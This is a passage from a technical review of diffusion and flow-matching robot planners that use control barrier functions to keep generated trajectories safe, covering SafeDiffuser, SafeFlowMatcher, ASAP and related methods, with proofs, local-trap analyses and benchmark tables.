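If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, such as when a waypoint is squeezed between two obstacles, the matrix has no inverse, so the formula fails.

### From unsafe noise to a safe plan

Forward invariance is not enough for a plan that starts as unsafe noise, so SafeDiffuser needs what Xiao and colleagues call finite-time diffusion invariance. This property holds if every waypoint satisfies $h \ge 0$ from some sampling step until the plan is complete.

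The proof for the basic "robust" variant has two cases. Let $h_0$ be a waypoint's barrier value in the initial noise. If $h_0 \ge c$, the condition stops $h$ from falling whenever it reaches $c$, and a theorem that Nagumo proved in 1942 then implies that it never drops below $c$. If $h_0 < c$, define the shortfall $V = c - h$. The barrier condition becomes

$$\frac{dV}{ds} \le -\varepsilon V,$$

so the shortfall decays at least exponentially, and after $K$ steps

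$$h(x_k^K) \ \ge\ c - (c - h_0)\,e^{-\varepsilon K}.$$

The right-hand side is non-negative if

$$c \ \ge\ |c - h_0|\,e^{-\varepsilon K}.$$

The margin $c$ is included because, with $c = 0$, the bound would approach zero exponentially from below without reaching it.

Take a waypoint that starts at the centre of an obstacle, where $h_0 = -1$, with $c = 0.1$ and $K = 256$. The condition is $0.1 \ge 1.1\,e^{-256\varepsilon}$, which gives $\varepsilon \ge \ln(11)/256$, or about 0.0094 per step. At that rate the bound on $h$ is still $-0.23$ halfway through sampling and only just passes zero at the end. (At the exact centre of an ellipse the gradient vanishes and no correction works, but random noise almost never lands there.)

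A rate that low also restricts waypoints that were never in danger. A waypoint whose noise value puts it 3.3 radii from the centre of a round obstacle could not finish closer than about 1.4 radii, because $h$ may fall by less than 1% of its excess over $c$ at each step. In the maze, Xiao and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 1$ and $c = 0.01$, which make the bound for a waypoint starting at $h_0 = -1$ positive by the fifth step. They found in practice that at least three steps were necessary.

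Some later authors reject the proof. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Flow Matching*, object that barrier functions assume a safe starting point, which noise is not. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *UniConFlow*, conclude that SafeDiffuser's certificate is invalid from the first step. This objection applies only to the proof's first case, since the second deals with unsafe starts. Dai and colleagues also argue that the randomness of diffusion rules out a guarantee, but SafeDiffuser corrects each step after drawing that step's random sample, so $v_k$ already contains the noise. In their 2023 preprint, Xiao and colleagues claimed invariance only "with almost probability 1", a qualification that the published theorems omit.

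Finite step size is a more serious gap. The proof treats sampling time as continuous, but the planner takes $K$ jumps, and *ASAP* (Huang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) points out that such guarantees do not carry over directly to a few large steps. If $h$ is convex and the planner evaluates its gradient at the start of the jump, the true value after the jump is at least the linear estimate, so the estimate errs toward safety. If $h$ is concave, as in a constraint to stay inside a circle, the true value can be lower than the estimate, and the jump may violate the constraint. The ellipses, roofs and joint limits in SafeDiffuser's tests are all convex or linear, so these tests provide little evidence about concave constraints.

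### Local traps

Consider a round obstacle of radius 1 with $h = p^2 + q^2 - 1$. Partway through denoising, two neighbouring waypoints lie at $(-0.05, 0)$ and $(0.05, 0)$, on either side of the centre. The gradient of $h$ points away from the centre, so the smallest correction pushes the first waypoint left to near $(-1, 0)$ and the second right to near $(1, 0)$. Both are now safe, but they are 2 apart instead of 0.1, and the straight segment between them crosses the whole obstacle.

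Further denoising does not fix this. Neighbouring states in the training data are close together, so the network's proposals pull the two waypoints towards each other. That pull points straight at the centre of the obstacle, and the barrier condition removes the component in that direction, so nothing moves either waypoint around the edge.

Xiao and colleagues count a jump like this as a local trap only if the waypoint has $h = 0$. Yang and colleagues later dropped that requirement to catch more failures. The robust variant is especially prone to traps because its constraint applies from the first sampling step. A waypoint inside the obstacle must move outwards at once, and one outside cannot enter, so the side each waypoint ends up on depends largely on the noise.

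Xiao and colleagues offer two remedies. The relaxed variant adds a slack variable $r_k$ to the condition for each waypoint,

$$\nabla h(x_k)\cdot\nu_k + \varepsilon\,\big(h(x_k)-c\big) + w\,r_k \ge 0,$$

and adds $r_k^2$ to the cost. While the weight $w$ is large, a small $r_k$ satisfies the condition cheaply and the waypoint can pass through the obstacle. Once $w$ reaches zero, the constraint is hard again. In the maze, $w$ is 100 until the last ten or so steps and zero after that. At the edge of the round obstacle, a weight of 100 means that the waypoint's own movement makes up only 0.04% of the shortfall and the slack absorbs the rest. For most of the sampling process, then, the constraint is almost switched off.

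The time-varying variant changes the obstacle instead. It requires $h(x_k) \ge \sigma$, where $\sigma$ starts below the barrier value of every noisy waypoint and rises to zero by the end of generation. In the maze, the obstacle starts as a point and grows into an ellipse, which has 8% of its full width ten steps before the end and 71% five steps before. The schedule stops at 99.7% of full width, slightly less than the theorem requires, so it guarantees only $h \ge -0.007$, although the lowest value in the tests was positive.

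The round obstacle above is convex but creates a trap, which contradicts Xiao and colleagues' claim that obstacles create no traps when all of them, and the unions of any that overlap, are convex. They recommend the robust variant in such cases based on that claim.

### What the tests found

The maze results come from 100 runs per method. The lowest barrier value is the minimum over all runs, so a negative value means that at least one run violated the constraint. Classifier guidance uses a gradient to move an unsafe waypoint towards safety, without a barrier condition.

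| Maze method | Lowest $h$, simple | Lowest $h$, harder | Score | Seconds per sampling step | Plans with at least 1 trapped point | Plans with at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | −0.983 | −0.894 | 1.598 | 0.006 | – | – |
| Clipping | 0.000 | −0.759 | 1.577 | 0.024 | – | – |
| Classifier guidance | −0.789 | −0.979 | 0.384 | 0.053 | – | – |
| SafeDiffuser, robust | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.519 | 0.106 | 100% | 100% |
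| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.557 | 0.107 | 46% | 17% |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1.543 | 0.107 | 47% | 21% |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed, last 10 steps only | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.527 | 0.011 | 39% | 8% |

The robust and relaxed variants finish with a worst value of 0.010, which is the margin $c$ that Xiao and colleagues set. They score slightly below Diffuser, but the standard deviations are between 0.17 and 0.33, so the differences mean little. The closed-form solution cuts the time per step to 0.007 s, so generating a plan over 256 steps takes under 2 s instead of 27 s.

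The scores don't reflect how serious the traps are. The robust variant scored 1.519 even though every one of its plans contained at least two trapped points. The added obstacles constrain the plan but are not in the standard maze simulator, so a simulated robot can presumably drive through one to reach the next waypoint. Xiao and colleagues list the relaxed and time-varying variants as free of local traps, but between 36% and 48% of those variants' plans contained at least one when the closed-form solutions were included.

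On the other robots, Xiao and colleagues tested only the robust variant, since they expected no local traps there.

| Test | Method | Lowest $h$, simple | Lowest $h$, harder | Score or reward | Seconds per sampling step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | Diffuser | −9.375 | −4.891 | 0.346 | 0.037 |
| Walker2D | Robust | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.312 | 0.183 |
| Walker2D | Robust, closed form | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.321 | 0.040 |
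| Hopper | Diffuser | −2.180 | −1.862 | 0.455 | 0.038 |
| Hopper | Robust | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.430 | 0.170 |
| Hopper | Robust, closed form | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.464 | 0.040 |
| Manipulation | Diffuser | −0.057 | −0.065 | 0.650 | 0.038 |
| Manipulation | Robust | 0.072 | 0.069 | 0.925 | 0.088 |
| Manipulation | Robust, closed form | 0.093 | 0.002 | 0.800 | 0.039 |

For the legged robots, the drop in score is again within the noise. In manipulation, the reward rose from 0.650 to 0.925, each with a standard deviation of 0.107. Xiao and colleagues suggest that keeping the joints within their limits also prevents collisions that the physics simulator would otherwise penalise. For the harder constraint, they estimated joint speed from consecutive waypoints because the diffusion model does not predict it.

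The barrier is still needed when the training data is safe. In a smaller maze, where the training trajectories all avoided the walls, Diffuser still sometimes planned paths through a wall, while SafeDiffuser, with the walls written as barriers, did not.

Other researchers have had much less success with the method. Dai and colleagues ran all three variants 1,000 times on a planar navigation task, and only 5% to 16% of the plans avoided the obstacles. The figure for Diffuser without any constraint was 11%, so the barrier made almost no difference. On a manipulation task, the variants' figure was 39% to 69%. These results are hard to reconcile with the 100 safe runs in the maze. Since the theorem covers unsafe starts, the choice of $\varepsilon$, $c$ and step size is a more likely cause than the one Dai and colleagues name, but their comparison does not separate the two. Whatever the cause,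 the guarantee seems easy to lose in a new implementation.

### The same idea for flow models

Dai and colleagues carry the approach over to flow matching in a planner called SafeFlow. With $s$ now running from 0 to 1, SafeFlow adds the smallest correction $u_k$ to each waypoint's learned velocity $v_k$ such that

$$\nabla h(x_k)\cdot(v_k + u_k) + \varphi\,h(x_k) \ge 0 .$$

A flow matching barrier function is a function $h$ that admits such corrections and is non-negative at every waypoint of the finished plan. The difference from SafeDiffuser is the gain $\varphi$, which is constant for safe waypoints but for unsafe ones grows without limit as $s$ approaches 1, fast enough that its integral is infinite.

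For example, if $\varphi = 2/(1-s)$ and a waypoint starts at $h_0 = -1$, the condition implies $h \ge -(1-s)^2$. This bound rises to $-0.25$ at $s = 0.5$, $-0.01$ at $s = 0.9$ and zero at $s = 1$. Any initial violation disappears by $s = 1$, so the planner needs no margin $c$ and doesn't have to calculate how large $\varepsilon$ must be for a given noise sample.

SafeFlow avoided the obstacles in all 1,000 navigation trials, while the same flow model without corrections avoided them in 11%. SafeFlow took 0.38 s per plan and the uncorrected model took 0.26 s. A diffusion model with the same barrier also avoided the obstacles in every trial, which suggests that the gain schedule matters more than the choice between diffusion and flow. With a seven-joint Franka arm, SafeFlow was again safe in every trial and the uncorrected flow model in 14%, but planning time nearly tripled, from 5.1 to 14.8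 s. The corrected paths also curved more sharply, as expected for paths that go around obstacles.

### Several robots at once

When several robots share a space, each is a moving obstacle for the others. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) adds a barrier for every pair of agents, so eight agents need 28 pairwise constraints in addition to their individual ones. The centralised version solves for all agents together. In the decentralised version, each agent solves its own program using predictions of its neighbours' positions, takes a share of the responsibility for each pairwise constraint, and adds a margin proportional to the largest prediction error.

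By default, MA-SafeDiffuser constrains only the first waypoint and relies on the model's smoothness over time to keep the rest safe, although it can constrain every waypoint for a fixed number of sampling steps. It also filters each move before execution. In a maze of 36 rooms, the centralised version cut violations per 700-step episode from 43 to 11 for four agents and from 87 to 40 for eight. The decentralised version cut them from 74 to 45 and from 89 to 71, and rewards hardly changed in either version. The counts include passing too close to a wall as well as hitting it, but they are still far above the zero one would expect from the invariance theorem.

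### What early correction buys

Correcting throughout sampling makes most sense when the constraint involves only part of the state. SafeDiffuser's plan for the hopper contains 11 state variables and 3 controls at each time step. The simple roof constraint depends only on height, so the smallest correction lowers the head without changing the joint angles. If this happens after the last sampling step, the head height may no longer match the joint angles, whereas the network can still adjust the legs after an earlier correction.

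The ablations of Xiao and colleagues support a weaker version of this argument. Correcting only at the last step could leave violations, while correcting over the last ten steps was enough to give safe, smoother paths. In the maze table, the variant that ignores the constraint until the last ten steps matches the fully relaxed variant on safety, scores about the same, and has fewer plans with two or more trapped points.

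Driving simulations provide better evidence for early correction. In *PC-Diffuser*, Ku and Lyu (2026) start with 68 simulated traffic scenarios in which a diffusion planner always crashed. At each denoising step, they take the network's current estimate of the finished plan, simulate a car following it, and reduce the car's speed where a barrier condition requires it. They then add noise back to the result so that denoising can continue. The car crashed in 10.3% of scenarios with this procedure and in 16.9% when they corrected only the final plan, a difference of just four or five scenarios. The corrections also shrank from one denoising step to the next, as expected if the network is adapting to them. Planning took five times as long as with the unmodified planner, compared with 1.5 times as long for a single correction.

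These results support repeated correction, but Ku and Lyu apply their barrier to a simulated car in physical time. They criticise SafeDiffuser and SafeFlow for enforcing invariance over the sampling steps, which does not certify the executed trajectory. In their scenarios, the SafeDiffuser variants still crashed 79% to 89% of the time.

Constraining every sampling step can also pull the plan away from what the network has learned. Yang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on SafeFlow, criticize it for this in *UniConFlow* and instead keep the correction small in the early stages of sampling. *SafeFlowMatcher* goes further and argues that constraining the intermediate plans is unnecessary because the robot never executes them.

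## The case for leaving early samples free and correcting late

A waypoint that lies inside an obstacle at sampling step 100 of 256 does no harm if it has left by step 256. Yang and colleagues build SafeFlowMatcher on this observation and argue that correcting earlier versions of a plan distorts it needlessly. The network takes each corrected sample as its next input, so moving one waypoint can shift others that were never near an obstacle.

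Correcting late also helps avoid local traps, because once the waypoints form a rough path, neighbouring waypoints are close together and the corrections mostly push them in the same direction.

### Predicting first, correcting afterwards

SafeFlowMatcher works in two phases. In the prediction phase, the flow model turns noise into a path without any constraint, usually in a single step. The result is rough and may cross obstacles. In the correction phase, sampling time $s$ restarts at 0 and the path $\tau$ follows a modified velocity,

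$$\frac{d\tau}{ds} = a\,(1-s)\,v_s(\tau),$$

plus whatever corrections safety requires. For a flow model trained on straight lines, $v_s(\tau)$ is the gap between the network's estimate of the finished plan and the current plan, divided by the remaining time $1-s$. The factor $1-s$ cancels that division, so the path moves towards the estimate at a steady rate $a$. If the estimate stayed fixed, the error from the prediction phase would shrink to $e^{-a}$ of its size, or about 14% for $a = 2$, the maze setting. The analysis assumes that the network's estimates are good for a nearly finished path at small $s$, where its training inputs were almost pure noise. In tests without the factor $1-s$, parts of the path drifted away near the end, and adding correction steps lowered the score.

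For each waypoint, a quadratic program finds the velocity $\nu_k$ closest to the modified one such that

$$\nabla h(x_k)\cdot\nu_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(h(x_k)-c\big)\,\big|h(x_k)-c\big|^{\rho} + w\,r_k \ge 0 .$$

The rate $\varepsilon$, margin $c$ and slack $r_k$ do the same jobs as in SafeDiffuser, and the weight $w$ falls to zero at a chosen time $s_w$. The exponent $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is new. It keeps the push strong when the shortfall is small, so an unsafe waypoint reaches the safe set in finite time instead of approaching it exponentially. If its barrier value at $s_w$ is $h_w$, it arrives no later than

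$$s_w + \frac{(c-h_w)^{1-\rho}}{\varepsilon\,(1-\rho)} .$$

In the maze, Yang and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $c = 0.01$. For a waypoint with $h_w = -1$, the formula's second term is about 20, but the correction phase lasts only 1 unit. Even if each of the 256 steps counts as one unit, the waypoint needs 20 steps, but the relaxation ends only about three steps before the finish. The formula therefore does not guarantee safety at these settings, although every plan in the main test was safe. With $\varepsilon$ halved to 0.25, the lowest barrier value was $-0.101$.

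### What the prediction phase contributes

Yang and colleagues ran each method 100 times in a maze with two added obstacles. One of the methods, SafeFM, uses the same trained flow model as SafeFlowMatcher but applies the barrier from the first step, with no prediction phase.

| Method | Lowest $h$ | Score | Plans with a local trap | Milliseconds per sampling step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, no barrier | −0.825 | 1.572 | 0% | 3.70 |
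| SafeDiffuser, robust | 0.010 | 1.435 | 100% | 4.67 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 0.010 | 1.442 | 72% | 4.72 |
| SafeFM, robust | 0.010 | 1.138 | 100% | 4.68 |
| SafeFM, relaxed | 0.010 | 1.401 | 12% | 4.74 |
| SafeFlowMatcher without relaxation | 0.010 | 1.622 | 2% | 4.76 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 0.010 | 1.632 | 0% | 4.71 |

The best evidence for the argument comes from comparing the two flow planners without relaxation. They use the same network, and adding the prediction phase cut the trap rate from 100% to 2%. The headline comparison, 0% against 72% for relaxed SafeDiffuser, is less informative because relaxed SafeFM, which has no prediction phase, already lowers the trap rate to 12%. Most of the gap therefore comes from replacing diffusion with flow matching.

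All the barrier methods take about the same time per step, so SafeFlowMatcher is faster only because it needs fewer steps. With eight correction steps, it produced a plan without traps in 0.042 s, compared with 1.208 s for SafeDiffuser's 256 steps. With four steps it took 0.023 s, but 17% of the plans had traps. Yang and colleagues describe these traps as small oscillations at an obstacle's edge, after which the path still reaches the goal. These runs solved the quadratic program in closed form. With a numerical solver, 13% of the plans had traps at 256 correction steps and none did at 16 or 32. The closed form and the numerical solver solve the same program, so the trap rate evidently depends on numerical details too.

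The prediction phase also makes the planner easier to tune. Yang and colleagues tried 30 combinations of $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$. SafeFlowMatcher had no traps in 28 of them, while SafeFM's trap rate was never below 17%. With six obstacles, SafeFlowMatcher had no traps however they divided 256 steps between the phases, while SafeDiffuser had traps in all 100 runs.

A test of the claim about distortion measured how far each barrier shifted the distribution of finished paths. The energy distance, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.061 for SafeFlowMatcher, 0.097 for SafeFM and 0.229 for SafeDiffuser. SafeFlowMatcher mainly changed the stretch where the unconstrained path broke the constraint, while the other two also moved waypoints elsewhere.

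It is less clear how long the prediction phase should be. In the maze, the score was 1.632 with either 1 or 16 prediction steps, but 1.404 with 8 steps, with a standard deviation of 0.538. A spread that large suggests that some runs failed, although Yang and colleagues call the quality largely unchanged. For block stacking, a single prediction step left too large an error, so they used 600 prediction steps and 400 correction steps. This gave a success rate of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for SafeDiffuser. The gain was much larger on the hopper, where SafeFlowMatcher scored 0.917, SafeFM 0.675 and SafeDiffuser 0.435.

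### Correcting a plan made in one step

If the early samples don't matter, a planner might as well skip them. Huang and colleagues do this in ASAP, short for arbitrary-step safe planning. An ordinary flow model predicts the velocity at one instant of sampling time, so a single large step can miss a curved path. ASAP uses MeanFlow, a type of model that learns the average velocity over a whole interval from $r$ to $s$,

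$$\mu = \frac{1}{s-r}\int_r^s v_z\,dz ,$$

and can therefore cross the interval in one step. With $K$ steps in total, the network proposes a new position $\hat x_k$ for each waypoint, and a quadratic program finds the smallest shift $u_k$ such that

$$h(\hat x_k) + \nabla h(\hat x_k)\cdot u_k \ \ge\ \sigma_{i+1} .$$

The threshold $\sigma$ rises to zero by the last step, as in SafeDiffuser's time-varying variant.

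The left side is a linear estimate of the barrier value after the shift, which can be badly wrong over a long step. Suppose a waypoint must stay inside a circle of radius 1, with $h = 1 - p^2 - q^2$, and the network proposes a point at distance 2 from the centre. There $h = -3$ and its gradient has length 4, so the program moves the waypoint inwards by 0.75, to distance 1.25, which is still outside the circle. SafeDiffuser's tests left out this concave case.

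ASAP avoids the error by using the signed distance to the edge of the safe set as $h$. For the circle, $h$ is 1 minus the distance from the centre. The proposed point has $h = -1$ and the gradient has length 1, so the program moves the waypoint by exactly 1, onto the edge. For any shape, wherever the signed distance is differentiable outside the safe set, its gradient has length 1 and points towards the nearest safe point, and $h$ rises by exactly the distance travelled until the waypoint gets there. Because $\sigma$ is never positive, the correction never has to move the waypoint past that point, so the linear condition is exact.

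Huang and colleagues' theorem follows directly. If the signed distance is differentiable at every proposed waypoint, the finished plan is safe for any number of steps, including one. They also call the condition free of conservatism and always feasible, in senses explained in the discussion of strictness. For barriers other than signed distances, the guarantee still holds if $h$ is convex. If $h$ curves downwards by at most $\mu_h$, the guarantee holds once $\mu_h U^2/(2K^2)$ is added to the threshold, where $U$ bounds the correction per unit of sampling time. This extra margin is therefore largest when $K = 1$.

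The differentiability condition fails wherever there is more than one nearest safe point, such as at the centre of a round obstacle. Random proposals almost never land exactly there, but neighbouring waypoints on either side of the centre satisfy the theorem's condition and can still get stuck in a local trap. Huang and colleagues do not report trap rates.

The ASAP paper compares ASAP with other planners on the usual tests. SAD-Flower, an earlier flow planner from the same group, applies barrier corrections throughout sampling.

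| Method | Maze, seconds | Hopper, seconds | Stacking, seconds | Maze score | Hopper score | Stacking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanFlow, no barrier | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.46 | 0.41 | 1.65 |
| SafeDiffuser | 17.08 | 1.03 | 68.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 | 1.60 |
| SAD-Flower | 35.84 | 1.66 | 37.21 | 1.44 | 0.43 | 1.45 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 15.50 | 1.13 | 38.14 | 1.30 | 0.39 | 1.35 |
| ASAP | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.46 | 0.41 | 1.75 |

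ASAP, SafeDiffuser and SAD-Flower satisfied every constraint. SafeFlowMatcher violated the hopper's height limit by 0.04 on average. Huang and colleagues attribute the violation to SafeFlowMatcher's slack term, which Yang and colleagues normally switch off for legged robots, so the two groups may have used different settings.

ASAP was at least 20 times faster than the other planners with safety guarantees, but this comparison overstates its advantage because Huang and colleagues used the same numerical solver for every method and kept the other planners' default step counts. With eight correction steps and the closed-form solution, SafeFlowMatcher took 0.042 s in Yang and colleagues' maze. ASAP's closed-form version takes 0.01 s, which makes it about four times faster on similar hardware. SafeFlowMatcher needs more than one correction step, because with only one it violated the maze constraint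 by 0.05.

In the maze, ASAP's score and standard deviation were identical to those of MeanFlow without a barrier. But the simulator leaves out the added obstacles, as it did in SafeDiffuser's maze tests, so this result is not evidence that a robot could follow the corrected path.

In the real-world test, a Franka arm picked up an ice cream and handed it to a customer through a shop window. A juicer that was absent from the demonstrations stood in the way. Over 20 trials with two plate positions and three hand positions, ASAP produced no violations, took 0.04 s per plan and delivered the ice cream to within a centimetre of the target. SafeDiffuser was also safe but took 13.23 s. Huang and colleagues give SafeDiffuser's task score as 0.30 in one place and 0.94 in another, so the test is weak evidence of which method does the task better. They computed violations from the generated trajectory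 and removed the juicer when a run looked dangerous, so the result concerns the safety of the plans rather than of the arm's actual motion.

### How late is late enough

With one sampling step, ASAP does the same as generating a plan freely and then moving each unsafe waypoint to the nearest safe point. With several steps, it can correct the plan during sampling. To test whether this helps, Huang and colleagues compared three schedules on the same network: correcting only the final plan, enforcing the full constraint at every step, and raising the threshold gradually as ASAP does.

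| Test | Sampling steps | Final plan only | Full constraint at every step | Rising threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | 4 | 1.15 | 1.45 | 1.75 |
| Moving a ball with a simulated hand | 3 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| Ice cream handover | 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

All three schedules gave safe plans. The rising threshold scored best each time, but each figure comes from only 20 trials. In block stacking, the standard deviations are about 0.8, so the rising threshold's lead over the full constraint could be chance. In the handover, the scores correspond to roughly 16, 14 and 20 successes. Still, correcting only at the end never scored best, which weakens the case for leaving all earlier samples free.

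Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, develop the rising threshold into a theory. They add a relaxation $e_i$ to the barrier,

$$\tilde h_i(x) = h(x) + e_i ,$$

where $e_0$ is large enough to make the initial noise acceptable and $e_i$ shrinks to zero by the last step. The points with $\tilde h_i \ge 0$ form a tube that contains the noise at first and narrows to the safe set. The planner must satisfy

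$$\tilde h_{i+1} \ge (1-\kappa)\,\tilde h_i, \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1 ,$$

at every step. This is the discrete barrier condition in sampling time, and the same induction shows that $\tilde h$ never becomes negative. At the last step $\tilde h = h$, so the plan is safe. As in SafeDiffuser, the correction comes after the random draw, so the proof holds for every draw.

In their experiments, the relaxation shrinks linearly from the initial violation plus 0.1. A waypoint that starts at $h = -1$ must therefore reach $-0.55$ halfway through sampling and $-0.11$ after 90% of it. ASAP's condition is the special case $\kappa = 1$, with $\sigma_i = -e_i$. Gadginmath and colleagues use a much smaller $\kappa$, which lets $\tilde h$ fall by at most 39% per unit of sampling time. Like a low $\varepsilon$ in SafeDiffuser, this also restricts waypoints that were never at risk of violating the constraint.

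Their argument about timing contradicts that of Yang and colleagues. They bound the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the corrected distribution of plans departs from the original, by

$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i \frac{\|u_i\|^2}{g_i^2}\,\Delta s ,$$

where $u_i$ is the correction per unit of sampling time, $g_i$ the noise level and $\Delta s$ the step size. The same push costs a hundred times less at $g = 1$ than at $g = 0.1$. They conclude that corrections should come early, while the model has settled only the coarse shape of the plan, and they criticise SafeFlowMatcher for correcting afterwards.

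The proof of this bound has a gap. Because the planner chooses its correction after seeing the noise, the smallest correction moves each sample that violates the condition exactly onto the condition's boundary. A positive fraction of the samples can then lie on a surface that has probability zero under the original model, so the divergence is infinite even though the bound is finite. The factor $1/g^2$ is still a reasonable rule of thumb, but it does not determine when to correct.

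The safety proof also has a practical limit, because the algorithm enforces a linear estimate of the condition and Gadginmath and colleagues do not bound the violation that may build up over many steps. They found no such violation in tests on images, simulated physics and robot manipulation. For waypoint constraints, ASAP's signed distance removes the error in the linear estimate.

### Soft guidance and adjustable penalties

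All these methods calculate how large a correction must be to satisfy the constraint. Soft guidance instead adds a gradient that points away from danger, with a strength that the designer chooses in advance. In effect, the planner tries to sample from

$$q(\tau)\ \propto\ p(\tau)\,e^{-\lambda\,c(\tau)} ,$$

where $p$ is the learned distribution, $c(\tau)$ a cost for violations and $\lambda$ the strength. Unsafe plans become less likely but not impossible. Suppose 99% of a model's plans are unsafe, each with a cost of 1. At $\lambda = 5$, every unsafe plan becomes about 150 times less likely relative to a safe one, yet 40% of the samples are still unsafe.

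Gadginmath and colleagues call such methods "probabilistic incentives". In Huang and colleagues' tests, classifier guidance reduced the average violation in block stacking from 0.31 with the unguided Diffuser to 0.11, but raised it from 0.04 to 0.14 on the hopper. In the maze, the violation rose from 0.22 to 0.69 and the score fell from 1.38 to 0.42, so fixed guidance can worsen a plan without making it safe.

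One remedy is to let the strength adjust itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (2025), look for the distribution closest to the learned one that satisfies the constraint $g(\tau) \le 0$ on average. Their primal-dual method alternates two updates at each sampling step:

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \frac{\beta}{2}\big(\nabla\log p(\tau) - \lambda\,\nabla g(\tau)\big) + \sqrt{\beta}\,z, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,g(\tau)\big).$$

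Here $\beta$ and $\eta$ are step sizes and $z$ is random noise. The first update is ordinary denoising plus guidance of strength $\lambda$. The second raises $\lambda$ while the plan violates the constraint and lowers it when the plan satisfies the constraint with a margin. Early samples may therefore violate the constraint, but the guidance strengthens if the violations continue. Their augmented Lagrangian method adds a quadratic penalty whose weight grows with every step. Their projected method replaces each sample with the nearest plan that satisfies the constraint.

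An average constraint can hold even if some plans are unsafe, because plans that are well within the limit offset them. Zhang and colleagues suggest constraining the average of $\max(g, 0)$ instead, which is zero only if violations have probability zero. Their proof that the primal-dual method converges requires infinitely many sampling steps and an accurate network, and they acknowledge that their approach does not guarantee every sample is safe. In the large maze, the primal-dual method cut the total violation from 12.4 to 0.069, and the augmented Lagrangian method cut it to 0.033. Each sampling step took 0.0028 s with the primal-dual method and 0.0029 s with the augmented Lagrangian method, compared with 0.0022 s for Diffuser and 0.222 s for SafeDiffuser with a numerical solver.

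### Barriers between consecutive waypoints

Zhang and colleagues also apply the barrier in physical time, by imposing the discrete condition with decay rate $\gamma$ on every pair of consecutive waypoints in the plan. This does not ensure that the robot can move from $x_k$ to $x_{k+1}$, so they assume that control inputs have no limits and that an inverse dynamics model exists, which returns the input that leads from one state to the next. They train a neural network as the inverse model. Assuming unlimited inputs excludes cases like the car that cannot brake hard enough.

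In the tests, the planners controlled two simulated robots with a limit on the speed of one joint. Each planner executed one action and then replanned.

| Robot | Method | Violation in plans | Violation in execution | Reward | Seconds per sampling step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Diffuser | 2.55 | 2.61 | 3,592 | 0.0026 |
| Hopper | SafeDiffuser | 0.00 | 0.28 | 3,514 | 0.9307 |
| Hopper | Projected | 0.00 | 0.29 | 3,547 | 0.9305 |
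| Hopper | Primal-dual | 0.10 | 0.43 | 3,551 | 0.0027 |
| Hopper | Augmented Lagrangian | 0.08 | 0.38 | 3,553 | 0.0031 |
| Swimmer | Diffuser | 8.38 | 1.12 | 57.4 | 0.0026 |
| Swimmer | SafeDiffuser | 0.00 | 0.65 | 60.4 | 0.9301 |
| Swimmer | Projected | 0.00 | 0.61 | 58.7 | 0.9049 |
| Swimmer | Primal-dual | 0.17 | 0.02 | 86.4 | 0.0027 |
| Swimmer | Augmented Lagrangian | 0.08 | 0.00 | 88.7 | 0.0029 |

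On the swimmer, the methods with perfect plans broke the limit far more in execution than the gentler methods, whose plans were slightly imperfect. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the inverse model, which is more accurate for plans that resemble the training data. The gentler methods stay closer to that data. On the hopper, the ranking was reversed.

In a third test, a ball had to avoid a moving obstacle whose future path was unknown. The violation rate was 37.7% for Diffuser, 25.8% for the projected method, 2.2% for the primal-dual method and 1.6% for the augmented Lagrangian method. A stricter barrier did not make the gentler methods safer. When Zhang and colleagues lowered $\gamma$ from 0.8 to 0.3, the primal-dual method's rate rose to 10.4%. They suspect that the stricter condition pushed the plans away from the training data, where the inverse model is less accurate.

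Errors in the inverse model also reduce task reward. With an error of 25%, the primal-dual method's reward on the hopper fell to 1,446. On the swimmer, executing two actions before replanning instead of one cut the reward from 86.4 to 7.9.

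## The case for putting barriers inside simulated rollouts

Zhang and colleagues needed an inverse model because their planners produced states, while a robot needs control inputs. A rollout starts from the inputs, so if the dynamics model is right, a barrier condition on the rollout applies to motions the robot can make.

Supporters also argue that a planner should account for its own safety corrections. In *Control Barrier Function Augmentation in Sampling-based Control Algorithm for Sample Efficiency*, Tao, Kim and colleagues (2021) point out that MPPI with a barrier filter on its output can get stuck like other filtered controllers, because the filter does not change how the planner samples. If the simulation includes the barrier, the planner can compare plans by their outcomes after correction.

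Looking ahead can make up for a weak barrier. With $h = d$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the one-step filter braked too late to stop the car approaching the wall at 4 m/s. A planner enforcing the same condition over a 1.6 s horizon must keep $v \le 2d$ along the whole approach. Full braking from 4.25 m just satisfies this limit and stops the car 25 cm from the wall. This works only if the random search finds the braking sequence.

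### How MPPI combines its rollouts

Let $v_0$ to $v_{H-1}$ be MPPI's current guess at the best inputs, and let $\epsilon_k^m$ be the Gaussian noise, with covariance $\Sigma_\epsilon$, that it adds to input $k$ in rollout $m$ of $M$. Yin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral*, give the cost of rollout $m$ as

$$S^m = \phi(x_H^m) + \sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\Big(q(x_k^m) + \lambda\, v_k^\top \Sigma_\epsilon^{-1}(v_k+\epsilon_k^m)\Big),$$

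where $q$ is the cost of a state, $\phi$ the cost of the last state, and the final term a cost on the inputs. The weights and the update are

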